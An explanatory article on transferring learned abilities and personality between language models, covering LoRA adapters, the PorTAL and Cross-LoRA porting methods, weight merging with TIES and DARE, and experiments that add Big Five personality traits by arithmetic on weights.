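# Packaging and transferring learned knowledge or personality between AI agents as purchasable modules

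## What a module for an AI agent can contain

A module for an AI agent is a package that transfers something one AI model has learned, such as an ability, facts or a way of behaving, to another model. Some modules are folders of plain text, while others are files of numbers or datasets for further training. Public sites already offer personas, skills and model add-ons for download, some free and some paid. Buying a module is like buying an app, except that the module changes a system that even its makers only partly understand. How much of what the first model learned transfers depends on the module's contents and the model that receives it.

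### Models, weights and agents

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the model processes billions or trillions of examples during training, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance when it makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Developers then refine the base model for a particular use, such as answering questions. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a good reason to copy a learned ability rather than train for it again.

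After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The model's output then depends on those weights and on the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. When a conversation ends, it is lost unless another program saves it.

An agent is a model plus software, called scaffolding, that supplies instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser. The scaffolding runs the model repeatedly so that the agent can pursue a goal over many steps. OpenClaw is an open-source program for running agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, describes an agent's workspace as a collection of plain text files. SOUL.md sets out the agent's personality, values and way of communicating. MEMORY.md holds what the agent should retain between sessions, AGENTS.md holds its rules of conduct, and each skill has a file that describes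 how it works. OpenClaw puts some of these files into the prompt at every turn, and the agent opens the others at the start of a session.

### Why nobody can simply cut a skill out of a model

A person can copy SOUL.md to another machine in a second, but no group of a model's weights is labelled "tax law" or "friendliness" for someone to copy. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that a model's knowledge is spread across billions of parameters, mostly weights, rather than stored in modules that someone could inspect.

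Researchers have looked for such modules with mixed results. Single facts come closest to having a specific location in a model. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes the standard finding that a model's recall of a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, depends disproportionately on a few blocks in its middle layers. An editing method named ROME can rewrite the fact there, but the matrix of weights it changes also stores other facts, and ROME has no explicit means of protecting them.

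Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, that a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Researchers have had more success interpreting patterns of activity across many neurons. Models can also store the same information in many places, so a component that strongly affects a behaviour may be only a small part of what produces it.

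Abilities are harder still, since they need many parts of the model to work together. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words when it processes a new one. They switched off different groups of heads, scored the model each time, and used statistics to work out which heads mattered for which task. In Llama and Qwen models, turning off as few as five heads cut scores on a target ability such as mathematics by up to 60%, while scores on unrelated tasks largely held up.

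A model needs the heads specific to a task to perform it, but those heads don't work well alone. When the researchers kept them and switched off most of the others, the model performed quite poorly. They also found some heads that many abilities depend on.

The best evidence that a skill can be cut from one model and pasted into another comes from a 2023 study by Panigrahi and colleagues, which Bair and colleagues cite. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned models on specific language tasks, identified small sets of neurons critical to the new skill, and grafted them into models without that training. Those models then had the skill. However, the skill came from a known and recent piece of training, which made it much easier to isolate than an ability that formed at some point during pre-training. The makers of most weight files in circulation likewise record only what one extra round of training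 changed.

### Capability, knowledge and character

Suppose an accountancy firm wants an agent for tax work. The agent should be able to prepare a return, which requires capability (what the model can do). It should also have this year's rates and each client's history, which are knowledge (what it can recall). The firm may also want the agent to query a doubtful deduction instead of accepting it, which depends on character (how the agent tends to behave). A seller can promise all three, but a package that supplies the rates may not improve the agent's judgement.

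Knowledge goes out of date. To change a single fact in a model's weights, such as the name of a country's head of state, developers must retrain, edit or patch the model, and Zhou and colleagues warn in their review that all three methods risk side effects on other abilities. Agents therefore keep much of their changeable knowledge in text outside the model. Zhou and colleagues divide an agent's memory into the state of the current task, records of past runs, general facts and rules of thumb, and information about particular users. These categories matter when memories are sold, because a buyer would want the rules of thumb and perhaps the records of past failures, but should not receive the previous owner's habits and preferences, which fall under separate privacy rules.

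Character is the vaguest of these terms. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives a usable definition of a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, as long as their values stay consistent. By this standard, a module that makes an agent greet people more warmly has transferred a tone of voice. A buyer would need to see how the agent acts in quite different situations before concluding that the module had transferred a character.

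The paper also reports a hypothesis that during pre-training a model picks up the personas of the many people who wrote its training text, and that later training assembles the assistant's character from fragments of those personas. If that is right, any model that receives a purchased character already has one, which the new character has to displace or cover.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three models towards 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones, and found little or no effect on general capabilities as measured by common benchmarks. This suggests that personality could be sold separately from abilities, although an average benchmark score can hide a change in how readily a model uses an ability.

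### Text, weights and training data

The simplest thing a module can contain is text that enters the context window at run time. Zhou and colleagues describe its effect as turning recall into recognition, because the model can use a passage in its context without having learned it beforehand. The text can be a reference document, which supplies facts, or a skill, which supplies procedures. A skill is a folder of written instructions that an agent reads when a task calls for it. Anyone can read such a module before installing it and correct a line afterwards. But context space is finite, long prompts can make performance worse, and models find information much less reliably when it sits in the middle of a long input. Written instructions also help only models that can follow them.

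Changes to the weights avoid these limits because they act in every session and take up no space in the prompt. Developers usually make them by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images. The developer can then pass on either the whole altered model or an adapter. An adapter is a small file of weight changes trained for one base model and added to it while the base stays fixed. The common kind today is called LoRA.

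Merging creates new weights by combining those of several models arithmetically, without further training. The simplest method averages each weight with its counterparts in the other models. A variant subtracts a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and adds the difference to another model. Because each weight needs a counterpart, the models ordinarily must share the same design, and merging works best when they derive from the same base model.

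For character, at least, weights seem to work better than text. Maiya and colleagues report that their training shaped the persona more effectively and with more control than a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation.

A module can also consist of training data from another model. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a more powerful and usually larger teacher by training on its outputs. The recipient gets a collection of answers and has to do the training itself. The teacher and student can have different designs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from the best models of the day. Distillation cannot advance the state of the art, because it needs a teacher that already has the ability.

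Persona vectors, a technique described in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), do not fit neatly into any of these carriers. Researchers compare a model's average internal activity when it displays a trait with the average when it does not, and the difference gives them a direction. Adding that direction to the model's activity while it runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. This does not change the model's weights, but it requires access to the model's internals, and Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found in one model may not work reliably in another.

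### What a buyer can install in which model

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Others offer closed models, keeping the weights on their own servers and letting customers send text and receive answers. Users of closed models cannot use most of the modules on the market.

Text works with almost any model, open or closed. Some of the agents Bau Lab lists run on Claude, Anthropic's closed model, and some on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The same kinds of files can serve both, which is evidence that a persona file will load on either model, but not that it will produce the same personality on each.

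Installing a weight file requires access to the model's weights, and the model must usually be the same base model the file was trained for. Some developers of closed models have partly worked around this by fine-tuning models for customers on their own servers. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve version of this service. On May 7, 2026, it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs. Their existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models, which for GPT-4.1 will happen on January 14, 2027. Training as a service is still available elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune models on their own data with a few lines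 of code. But someone who has built an agent on a closed model can, in most cases, install only text.

A closed model is poorly suited to receiving a module, but it can still be a good source of one, because anyone who collects enough of its answers can train a different model on them.

Researchers were sharing weight modules well before agents became products. *AdapterHub* (Pfeiffer, Rücklé and colleagues, 2020) presented a software library and a free public website for exchanging adapters, which were then small extra layers inserted into a model. Adapters appealed mainly because they were small. BERT-Base, a widely used language model of the period, took up 440 megabytes, and two fully fine-tuned copies of it needed as much storage as 125 versions built with adapters. On eight standard language tasks, the adapters performed about as well as full fine-tuning. However, an adapter worked only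 with the model it was trained on, and Pfeiffer and colleagues left the problem of mapping adapters between models to future work.

Eight cases, most of them recent, cover all three carriers:

| Case | Carrier | What it tries to move |
|---|---|---|
| PorTAL, a method for moving an adapter to a newer model | Weights | Capability |
| Personality Vector experiments, which add personality by arithmetic | Weights | Character |
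| DeepSeek-R1 and the distillation campaigns of 2026 | Training data | Capability |
| Subliminal learning, in which traits pass through unrelated data | Training data | Character |
| Claw Mart, a shop for persona files | Text | Character |
| Skills and memories that one model writes and another uses | Text | Capability and knowledge |
| ClawHub, a registry of skills | Text, sometimes with scripts | Capability |
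| Civitai and Hugging Face, sites that distribute adapters | Weights | Capability |

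## A fine-tuned adapter moved to a newer model: PorTAL

Suppose the accountancy firm has trained an adapter for tax work on an open-weight model, and six months later a better model comes out. The firm would like to use its adapter with the new model, but usually it can't, because an adapter is a set of corrections to one particular set of weights. In July 2026 Ramp Labs, the research group of the financial software company Ramp, published a method called PorTAL that stores a learned task in a form several models can use.

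### What a LoRA file contains

Much of the work inside a language model is matrix multiplication. A layer receives a list of numbers x that represents the text so far, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, and passes on the result. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that the change a single task requires is much simpler than the matrix itself. They froze W and trained a small correction beside it, so that the layer's output h becomes

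h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

W has d rows and k columns, A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r, called the rank, is small. A reduces x to r numbers, each measuring how strongly x points in one direction, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. At rank 8, the correction to a given matrix can respond to only eight directions in its input. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune the training settings when a developer tries a different rank.

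A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, A and B have 32,768 entries each, or 65,536 together, which is 1/256 as many as the original. Developers can reduce storage further by correcting only some of a model's matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value attention matrices in GPT-3, at rank 4, and the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In their tests on four families of language model, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

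Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base model. After training, the developer can add (α/r)BA to W, and the merged model runs as fast as the base model. Subtracting the same term restores the original weights. The update is so far like a task vector, which is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's, but compressed.

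### Why the file fits one base model

The simplest obstacle is size. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, represents each piece of text internally as 2,560 numbers, while the larger Qwen3-8B uses 4,096. An A matrix with 2,560 columns cannot multiply a list of 4,096 numbers. A new generation can also differ in its number of layers and type of attention. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, with its successor Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24. In 18 of those 24 layers, the successor uses a different form of attention that lacks the same query, key and value matrices, so many of the old corrections have no matching matrix to modify.

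Matching sizes would not be enough, because the directions that A responds to have meaning only inside the model that produced them. If a new model held exactly the same information as the old one but with its internal coordinates rotated, it would produce Rx where the old model produced x. The old adapter would then compute BARx, which is the wrong correction. The correct adapter would be BAR⁻¹, or SBAR⁻¹ if the layer's outputs were also rotated, by S. Real successors are not exact rotations of their predecessors, so no exact R and S exist, and a translated adapter can only be an approximation.

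Chen and colleagues measured how well adapters worked after a mild update to Qwen3-4B that changed only the weights, not the architecture or vocabulary. They had trained personal adapters for 19 users to predict which of 15 tags each user would give a film. The adapters loaded on the updated model without any error, but average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, a drop that a buyer who checked only that the file loaded would have missed. The updated model got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. A general film-tagging adapter made for the updated model scored only 44.5%, so the copied adapters still held useful information about their users.

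The obvious remedy is to retrain the adapter, which takes computing time and the original data. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ReLoRA* that a company with 2,000 adapters, each taking four hours to retrain on a high-end chip, would need 8,000 chip-hours every time the base model changed. The adapter's owner often can't control when the base model changes. Apple, for example, let app developers train adapters for the language model built into its devices, but each adapter worked with only one version of the model. Apple's page *Foundation Models adapter training* now lists version 26.0.0 of the toolkit as the last release and as incompatible with version 27 of the operating systems. In June 2026, a developer asked about a replacement in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* and learned that Apple had stopped supporting adapters altogether.

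### Copying the file or translating it

Where the shapes match, the simplest option is to copy the adapter and accept somewhat worse performance. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B further on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, and attached the same old adapter after each stage. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, every updated model with the adapter did worse than the original model with it, but better than the updated model without it. The adapter did best on the last of the four models, so the loss didn't simply grow with further training. The researchers suggest this may be because news resembles the text Llama first learned from.

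Translation methods try to do better by comparing the weights of the two base models. They use the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a set of input directions, a set of output directions, and a number for each pair that gives its strength. The strongest directions account for most of what the matrix does. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) takes the 320 strongest directions of each matrix in the old model and of its counterpart in the new one. It fits a linear map that brings the old directions as close as possible to the new ones, then projects the old update onto the aligned directions. The method needs no training data and should take less than 20 minutes on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. This would suit a marketplace well, since the buyer needs only the adapter file and the two base models.

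In *LoRA-X*, Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) design the adapter for transfer before training it. It can only change the strengths of directions the base model already has. To transfer it, they project it onto the corresponding directions of the target model, but only in layers where the two models are similar enough. They tested this mainly on image generators. An adapter for a blue-fire style, moved from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a trimmed version of the same model, scored 0.307 on a measure of image quality and fidelity to the prompt, while one trained directly on the target scored 0.296. An ordinary LoRA of rank 32 scored 0.247 after the same projection, compared with 0.315 for direct training. So the method mostly helps sellers who planned for transfer, rather than those selling the many ordinary adapters already in circulation. Farhadzadeh and colleagues also expect transfer between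 different model families to be hard, because their measure of similarity drops sharply there.

### How PorTAL regenerates an adapter

*PorTAL* (Geist, 2026) trains a small network to generate adapters instead of translating a finished one. Only the network's last step is specific to a base model. The design has three parts.

Each task has a latent, a list of 256 numbers that training adjusts until it captures what distinguishes that task from the others. The latent's length does not depend on the dimensions of any base model.

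A decoder shared by all the base models takes the latent and a code for the layer and produces two small matrices, Â and B̂, whose width is the same for every base model. This decoder contains most of the network's parameters.

The last part is a thin alignment, and each base model has its own. It consists mainly of linear maps that resize the standard matrices to fit the base model: A = ÂP and B = QB̂. P and Q do roughly the job of R⁻¹ and S in the rotation example. PorTAL learns P and Q by training on the tasks, whereas Cross-LoRA calculates its maps from the weights of the two models.

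Geist trained all three parts together on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, whose weights stayed frozen. For each question, the network generated an adapter, the base model computed the probability of the correct answer with the adapter attached, and training adjusted the network to raise that probability. The training had to be balanced, because otherwise performance on hard tasks collapsed to the level of guessing and the smaller model dominated the training of the latents.

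To move the tasks to a new model, Geist froze the latents and the decoder and trained only a fresh alignment for the new model. Training took five passes over a calibration set of up to 2,000 examples per task. The result is a normal LoRA adapter of rank 8 on the query and value matrices of every layer. The adapters that Geist trained directly for comparison were much larger, with rank 16 on all the attention matrices and the feed-forward layers.

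### Recovered lift and retention

The test used 14 standard multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, common sense, reading comprehension and similar skills. After adjusting for answer length, the software took the answer a model rated most probable as its choice, so the models didn't have to write anything.

There are two common ways to express how much of an adapter survives a move. Retention divides the accuracy of the transferred version by the accuracy of an adapter trained directly on the new model. Recovered lift first subtracts what the new model could already do:

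recovered lift = (transferred − base) / (direct − base)

The accuracies below, for Qwen3-8B, come from Ramp Labs' *PorTAL*, and the percentages follow from them.

| On Qwen3-8B, which PorTAL had not seen in training | Accuracy | Retention | Recovered lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.667 | 84% | 0% |
| Cross-LoRA | 0.685 | 86% | 14% |
| Adapter generator trained from scratch on this model | 0.785 | 99% | 92% |
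| PorTAL | 0.792 | 99.6% | 98% |
| Adapter trained directly | 0.795 | 100% | 100% |

Cross-LoRA's retention is 0.685/0.795, or 86%, but a buyer who installs nothing already has 84%. The direct adapter raised accuracy by 0.128 and Cross-LoRA by 0.018, about a seventh as much. A seller could therefore truthfully advertise 86% retention for a module that did very little.

PorTAL also did well on Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with a different architecture and vocabulary. The base model scored 0.595, a direct adapter 0.778 and PorTAL 0.767, so PorTAL achieved 94% of the direct adapter's gain. This is the more surprising of the two results, because the latents were trained with two Qwen models.

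Retention also overstated how well Cross-LoRA worked in its original tests, because there was little gain to transfer. Xia and colleagues report that directly trained adapters improved on the base models by an average of 0.976% and transferred ones by 0.848%, about 87% as much. The share recovered varied widely between individual tests. On Llama-3.2-3B, direct training raised the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 0.684 to 0.708, and the transferred adapter recovered 93% of that gain. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, direct training raised the score more, from 0.566 to 0.609, but the transferred adapter recovered only about 2% of the gain.

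However, recovered lift becomes meaningless when the direct adapter doesn't improve accuracy. On ARC-Easy, direct training made the same Llama model slightly worse, so the formula divides by a negative number. A buyer should ask for all three accuracies.

The 98% is also an average, but a customer usually wants one task. Ten of the 14 tasks recovered between about 80% and 110% of the lift. OpenBookQA, which requires combining a science fact with general knowledge, recovered only about 42%. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, recovered about 57%, and HellaSwag about 61%. Geist attributes the low recoveries to competition between the tasks for the shared decoder during training. Doubling the rank of the generated adapters made the overall result worse and changed which task did poorly.

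### How much the refit contributes

It is unclear how much of PorTAL's success comes from the stored latents and how much from the refit. The refit used up to 2,000 examples per task, the same limit as the original training, from the 14 tasks that Geist then tested. Someone with that much data could train an adapter directly. An adapter generator trained from scratch on Qwen3-8B alone reached 0.785, so reusing the latents gave at most a small advantage when data were plentiful.

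The runs with less data are better evidence that something carried over. PorTAL reached an accuracy of about 0.77 with roughly 500 examples per task, while an adapter trained directly needed about 1,000. Geist scored these runs after the final pass over the data but the main results after the best pass, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. On this evidence, PorTAL saves about half the examples and half the computation, which is useful to a company that maintains many adapters but more modest than the 98% figure suggests. Geist does not report repeating the refit with random numbers in place of the learned latents, which would be an obvious further check.

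Geist also did not test whether a buyer could fit the alignment once, using public tasks, and then load the latent for a task on which they have no data. This case matters most for selling modules because, if it worked, a seller could supply a new skill as 256 numbers, about one kilobyte, to anyone with the decoder and a fitted alignment. In the published experiments, every task that Geist tested had also supplied examples for the refit, so for now a buyer needs task data as well as the file.

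### Plain copying and generated text

Cross-LoRA may also have been a weak baseline. *On the Importance of Trivial Baselines*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared ways of moving adapters between related base models without retraining. Direct copying consistently worked better than both Cross-LoRA and ProLoRA, a successor to LoRA-X that accepts ordinary adapters. Transfer worked better when the two models' weights were more similar.

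One possible reason lies in Cross-LoRA's formula. When the old and new matrices have the same shape, the fitted map turns the old directions exactly into the new ones, and the transferred update becomes UUᵀ(BA)VVᵀ, where U and V contain the new matrix's strongest directions. Cross-LoRA therefore copies the part of the old update that already lies along those directions and deletes the rest, without rotating anything to suit the new model.

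Other tests of translation are not much more encouraging. In *GRAFT*, Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same text through Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it that also handles images, then used the internal activity of both to fit a linear map between them. They started training on ten text tasks from old adapters, and the final accuracy averaged 83.66% when the adapters were translated with the map and 83.00% when they were copied unchanged. Chen and colleagues tried LoRASuite, a published translation method, on the upgrade from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. The translated adapters scored 8.9% on film tags, far below the 26.3% that the new model scored with no adapter. LoRASuite's released code did not support these two models, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version from the equations, and the original developers might have done better.

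PorTAL addresses a harder problem, so none of this refutes it. An adapter can't be copied unchanged between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B because their matrices have different sizes. PorTAL also trains on the new model, unlike the methods in the ICML study. But when a developer has only updated a model, the buyer should try copying the adapter unchanged first.

The ICML study also found that adapters kept their benefit fairly easily on multiple-choice questions but lost much of it when the model had to translate text, which is a more worrying result for PorTAL. One plausible reason is that a multiple-choice answer stays correct as long as the model ranks the right option above three or four others, while a translation requires dozens of choices in a row, each of which depends on the previous ones. However, *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025), which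 introduced ProLoRA, reports only minor differences between trained, transferred and copied adapters in two tests of written output, one of them summarising conversations. Those tests scored the overlap in wording with a reference text, which is a rough measure of quality.

Geist leaves generated text to future work, so nobody knows whether PorTAL would preserve an adapter for drafting letters to a tax authority. The experiments also don't cover character or agent work, which requires choosing tools and recovering from mistakes over many steps. A score on 14 multiple-choice tests cannot show whether the firm's agent still questions a doubtful deduction after the move. No one has checked whether porting an adapter also carries over hidden faults like those found in adapters that people trade online.

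### Using the old model as the teacher

Heirloom, a system by Chen and colleagues, recreates an adapter on a new model without the original labelled data, which is often the hardest thing for a buyer to obtain. It runs the old base model with its adapter on a set of inputs, records the answers, and trains a new adapter on the new model to reproduce them, a small-scale use of distillation. In an upgrade from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, the old personal model tagged 58.9% of films correctly, and the new model with a general film-tagging adapter tagged 46.7% correctly. Heirloom reached 59.5% using descriptions of films the user had tagged before, without the tags, and 56.7% using film descriptions the new model made up.

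The gain came from the adapter. When the researchers used the old model without the personal adapter as the teacher, accuracy fell to 43.9%. The process was practical on a phone, taking 38 minutes and a fifth of the battery.

Writing was again harder to judge and to improve. On the task of writing news headlines in a user's style, Heirloom scored slightly below the old model on one upgrade and slightly above it on another. Retraining on the user's own headlines did better than Heirloom on both. Headlines are also short, and Heirloom's teacher generated at most 32 tokens (word fragments) for each.

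This may be the most realistic way for a buyer to keep an adapter through an upgrade, because the new model can generate the questions and the old base model can answer them with the adapter loaded. The buyer therefore has to keep a copy of the old base model until the transfer is done.

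## Personality added by arithmetic on weights: the Personality Vector experiments

A LoRA adapter stores a compressed version of the changes fine-tuning makes to a model. A developer can also keep the full set of changes and scale it, add it to another model or subtract it. In 2025, researchers at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea used this arithmetic to give language models personality traits without training those models further.

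### Task vectors

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the method, which starts from a task vector, τ:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

To install it in a model with weights θ, the developer multiplies it by a scaling factor λ and adds it:

θ(new) = θ + λτ

If θ is the original base model and λ is 1, the result is the fine-tuned model. A λ of 0.5 gives weights halfway between the two, and a negative λ moves the model away from the fine-tuned behavior. The formula becomes useful when θ is a different fine-tuned version of the same base, such as one trained to write Korean.

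Problems start when a developer adds two vectors at once. Suppose the accountancy firm wants an agent that is outgoing with clients and careful with figures, and has a vector for each trait. The table shows what happens to two invented weights, with λ set to 1.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Change in the "outgoing" vector | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Change in the "careful" vector | +0.02 | −0.04 |
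| Result of plain addition | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Result of TIES | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Both vectors raise the first weight. The outgoing vector also raises the second, but the careful vector lowers it. Their sum is +0.02, so the second weight still rises, by a third as much as it would with the outgoing vector alone.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) proposed a remedy called TIES, which has three steps. First, it trims each vector by resetting all but the largest changes to zero. In tests on eleven tasks, keeping only the largest 20% worked about as well as keeping everything, so most of a task vector is dispensable. Second, for each weight, TIES adds up the positive and negative changes separately and chooses the sign with the larger total. If both weights in the example survive the trimming, the second weight's sign is positive, because +0.06 outweighs −0.04. Third, TIES averages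 only the changes that have the chosen sign, which gives +0.03 for the first weight and +0.06 for the second. The second weight therefore keeps all of the outgoing vector's change and none of the careful vector's.

DARE, described in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), instead sets a random proportion p of the changes in each vector to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. With p at 0.5, the remaining changes double, so the second weight moves by +0.12, −0.08, +0.04 or 0, with equal probability. The average is +0.02, the same as for plain addition, so DARE does not resolve the conflict at any single weight. But both changes remain at only one weight in four, or one in 100 if p is 0.9, and at many others only one vector's change remains. Yu and colleagues found that they could drop 90% or even 99% of the changes without affecting a model's abilities.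 Developers can also combine DARE with TIES.

Both methods still lose some performance in merging. When Yadav and colleagues merged versions of T5-large, an older Google language model, the separate versions averaged 88.8 on their own tasks. The merged model scored 59.6 with simple weight averaging, 73.3 with plain task arithmetic and 76.9 with TIES. A single model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1, which shows that one model of this size can learn them all and that the loss came from the merging.

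### Ten personality models

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) used the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They fine-tuned ten versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for the high and one for the low end of each trait, and did the same with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training each version on 10,000 example dialogues took about 40 minutes on two high-end chips. They then subtracted the original model's weights from each version's weights, which gave ten personality vectors per model. A Llama vector has one number for each of the model's 8 billion weights and takes up roughly 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a seller would want to compress it.

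Sun and colleagues measured personality mainly with the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire. Because models give unreliable answers when they rate themselves, the researchers turned the items into interview questions, let the model answer in its own words, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Ten people scored 400 of the same answers, and their scores had a correlation of 0.92 with GPT-4o's, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also had each model write a 300-word self-introduction and used software to count the types of words associated with each trait, such as polite words for agreeableness.

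The questionnaire scores for Llama show that the fine-tuning itself worked, though not evenly:

| Trait | Trained low | Original model | Trained high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.06 | 4.24 | 5.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.02 | 3.65 | 4.89 |
| Extraversion | 1.95 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| Agreeableness | 1.33 | 4.24 | 4.69 |
| Neuroticism | 2.20 | 2.57 | 4.38 |

Sun and colleagues then added each vector to the original model at 20 strengths, from 0.1 to 2.0. Trait scores correlated with strength at above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for an existing method that adjusts the activity of selected neurons. Strengths above 1 exaggerated a trait beyond its level in the fine-tuned model. With the low-agreeableness vector at 1.0, the model wrote that it only cared about people who could help it reach its goal, and at 2.0 it told the reader "you're just a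 pawn in my game". The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, stayed roughly level throughout. A seller could therefore ship one file and let the buyer choose the strength.

### Combining and reversing traits

A realistic personality needs several traits at once, so the researchers built all 32 combinations of high and low settings for five traits, each at four strengths. The average correlation between the intended strength and the questionnaire score fell to 0.58 with plain addition. TIES made almost no difference, and DARE raised it to 0.65. Instruction-following also got worse once the five scaling factors added up to more than 2, so each trait could only be added fairly weakly.

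A prompt made of adjectives, such as "very" outgoing or "a bit" anxious, reached 0.83 on the same test. In the self-introductions, the best vector method and the prompt scored about the same, at 0.30 and 0.29. So a buyer who wants a particular profile of scores can get closer to it with a prompt. The vectors might be more stable in long conversations, where Sun and colleagues note that prompted personalities tend to drift, but the paper's tests used single questions and short texts.

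The vectors interfere with one another because they overlap. Sun and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, and found values above 0.3 across the ten. Models trained on similar tasks can still conflict when merged. In *Stay Unique, Stay Efficient*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025) merged a model that reads house numbers with one that reads handwritten digits, the most similar task they had, and performance on house numbers still fell substantially. They recommend storing a compact correction for each task, which takes about 1% extra storage per task, instead of merging everything into one set of weights.

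Sun and colleagues also tried to reverse traits by subtracting personality vectors. All ten subtractions lowered the trait score, although subtracting a low-trait vector should raise it and the paper says that it did. Extraversion, for example, started at 2.80 and fell to 1.35 when they subtracted the high vector and to 2.75 when they subtracted the low one. The altered models also began to answer with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. The researchers suggest that every vector contains a general way of chatting and expressing emotion as well as its trait, and that subtraction removes both. If so, a buyer of an "extraversion" vector would get that manner of talking too.

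### Installing the vectors in other models

Sun and colleagues tried the vectors on models that play historical or fictional characters, on Korean and Chinese models, and on a model that interprets images. Adding the high-extraversion vector raised a Beethoven model's extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9. The model had described itself as shy since childhood, but after the change it replied, "I am not shy. I am a master of my craft."

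The vectors came from English dialogues but also shifted extraversion in models for other languages, mostly upward. The high vector raised the Korean model's score from 3.15 to 4.44, while the low vector lowered it only to 3.00. The Chinese model's score rose from 2.25 to 3.75 with the high vector and fell to 2.13 with the low one. In the original English model, the low vector had lowered the score by 0.85.

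The recipe for these transfers was not neutral towards the receiving model. The Beethoven and Korean merges took the form

θ(new) = θ(base) + 0.6 τ(recipient) + 1.4 τ(personality)

so each kept only 60% of the changes that had made it a Beethoven or a Korean model, and received the personality at 140%. The Korean model became slightly worse at following instructions, and the image model, merged with the same factors, slightly worse at understanding images. Someone installing a personality in a tax agent this way would need to test the tax work again.

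All the recipient models were derived from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as were the vectors added to them. The researchers trained a separate set of vectors for Qwen and did not try to transfer vectors between the two model families. They also did not fine-tune the recipients directly on personality traits (for example, the Korean model on extraversion), so recovered lift cannot be calculated.

### Character or a way of talking

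These scores mostly measure how a model describes itself. The system prompt in the tests even told the model to imagine that it was a real person, so the vectors were shaping a role it had already been given. A model playing Voldemort with the low-conscientiousness vector answered that "plans are for the weak". That answer lowers a questionnaire score, but nobody checked whether the model had become worse at planning. Similarly, a conscientiousness score of 4.89 would show the accountancy firm that its agent describes itself as careful, but the firm needs to know whether the agent notices when two figures don't match.

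The image experiment comes closest to testing a disposition. The researchers selected photographs that people with a strong trait had liked on Flickr, then asked a high-trait and a low-trait model how each scene made them feel. Ten human judges generally found that the model whose personality matched the photograph responded more favourably. The trait did carry over to a new situation, although the responses were expressions of feeling, not decisions.

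Sun and colleagues also compared the internal activity of a fine-tuned model with that of the original model given a personality prompt. The two were very similar, with cosine similarities above 0.90 at every layer. They conclude that the original model already represents these traits and that the vector brings them out. If so, most of the personality is already in the buyer's model, and the vector contains much less information than a 16-gigabyte file could hold.

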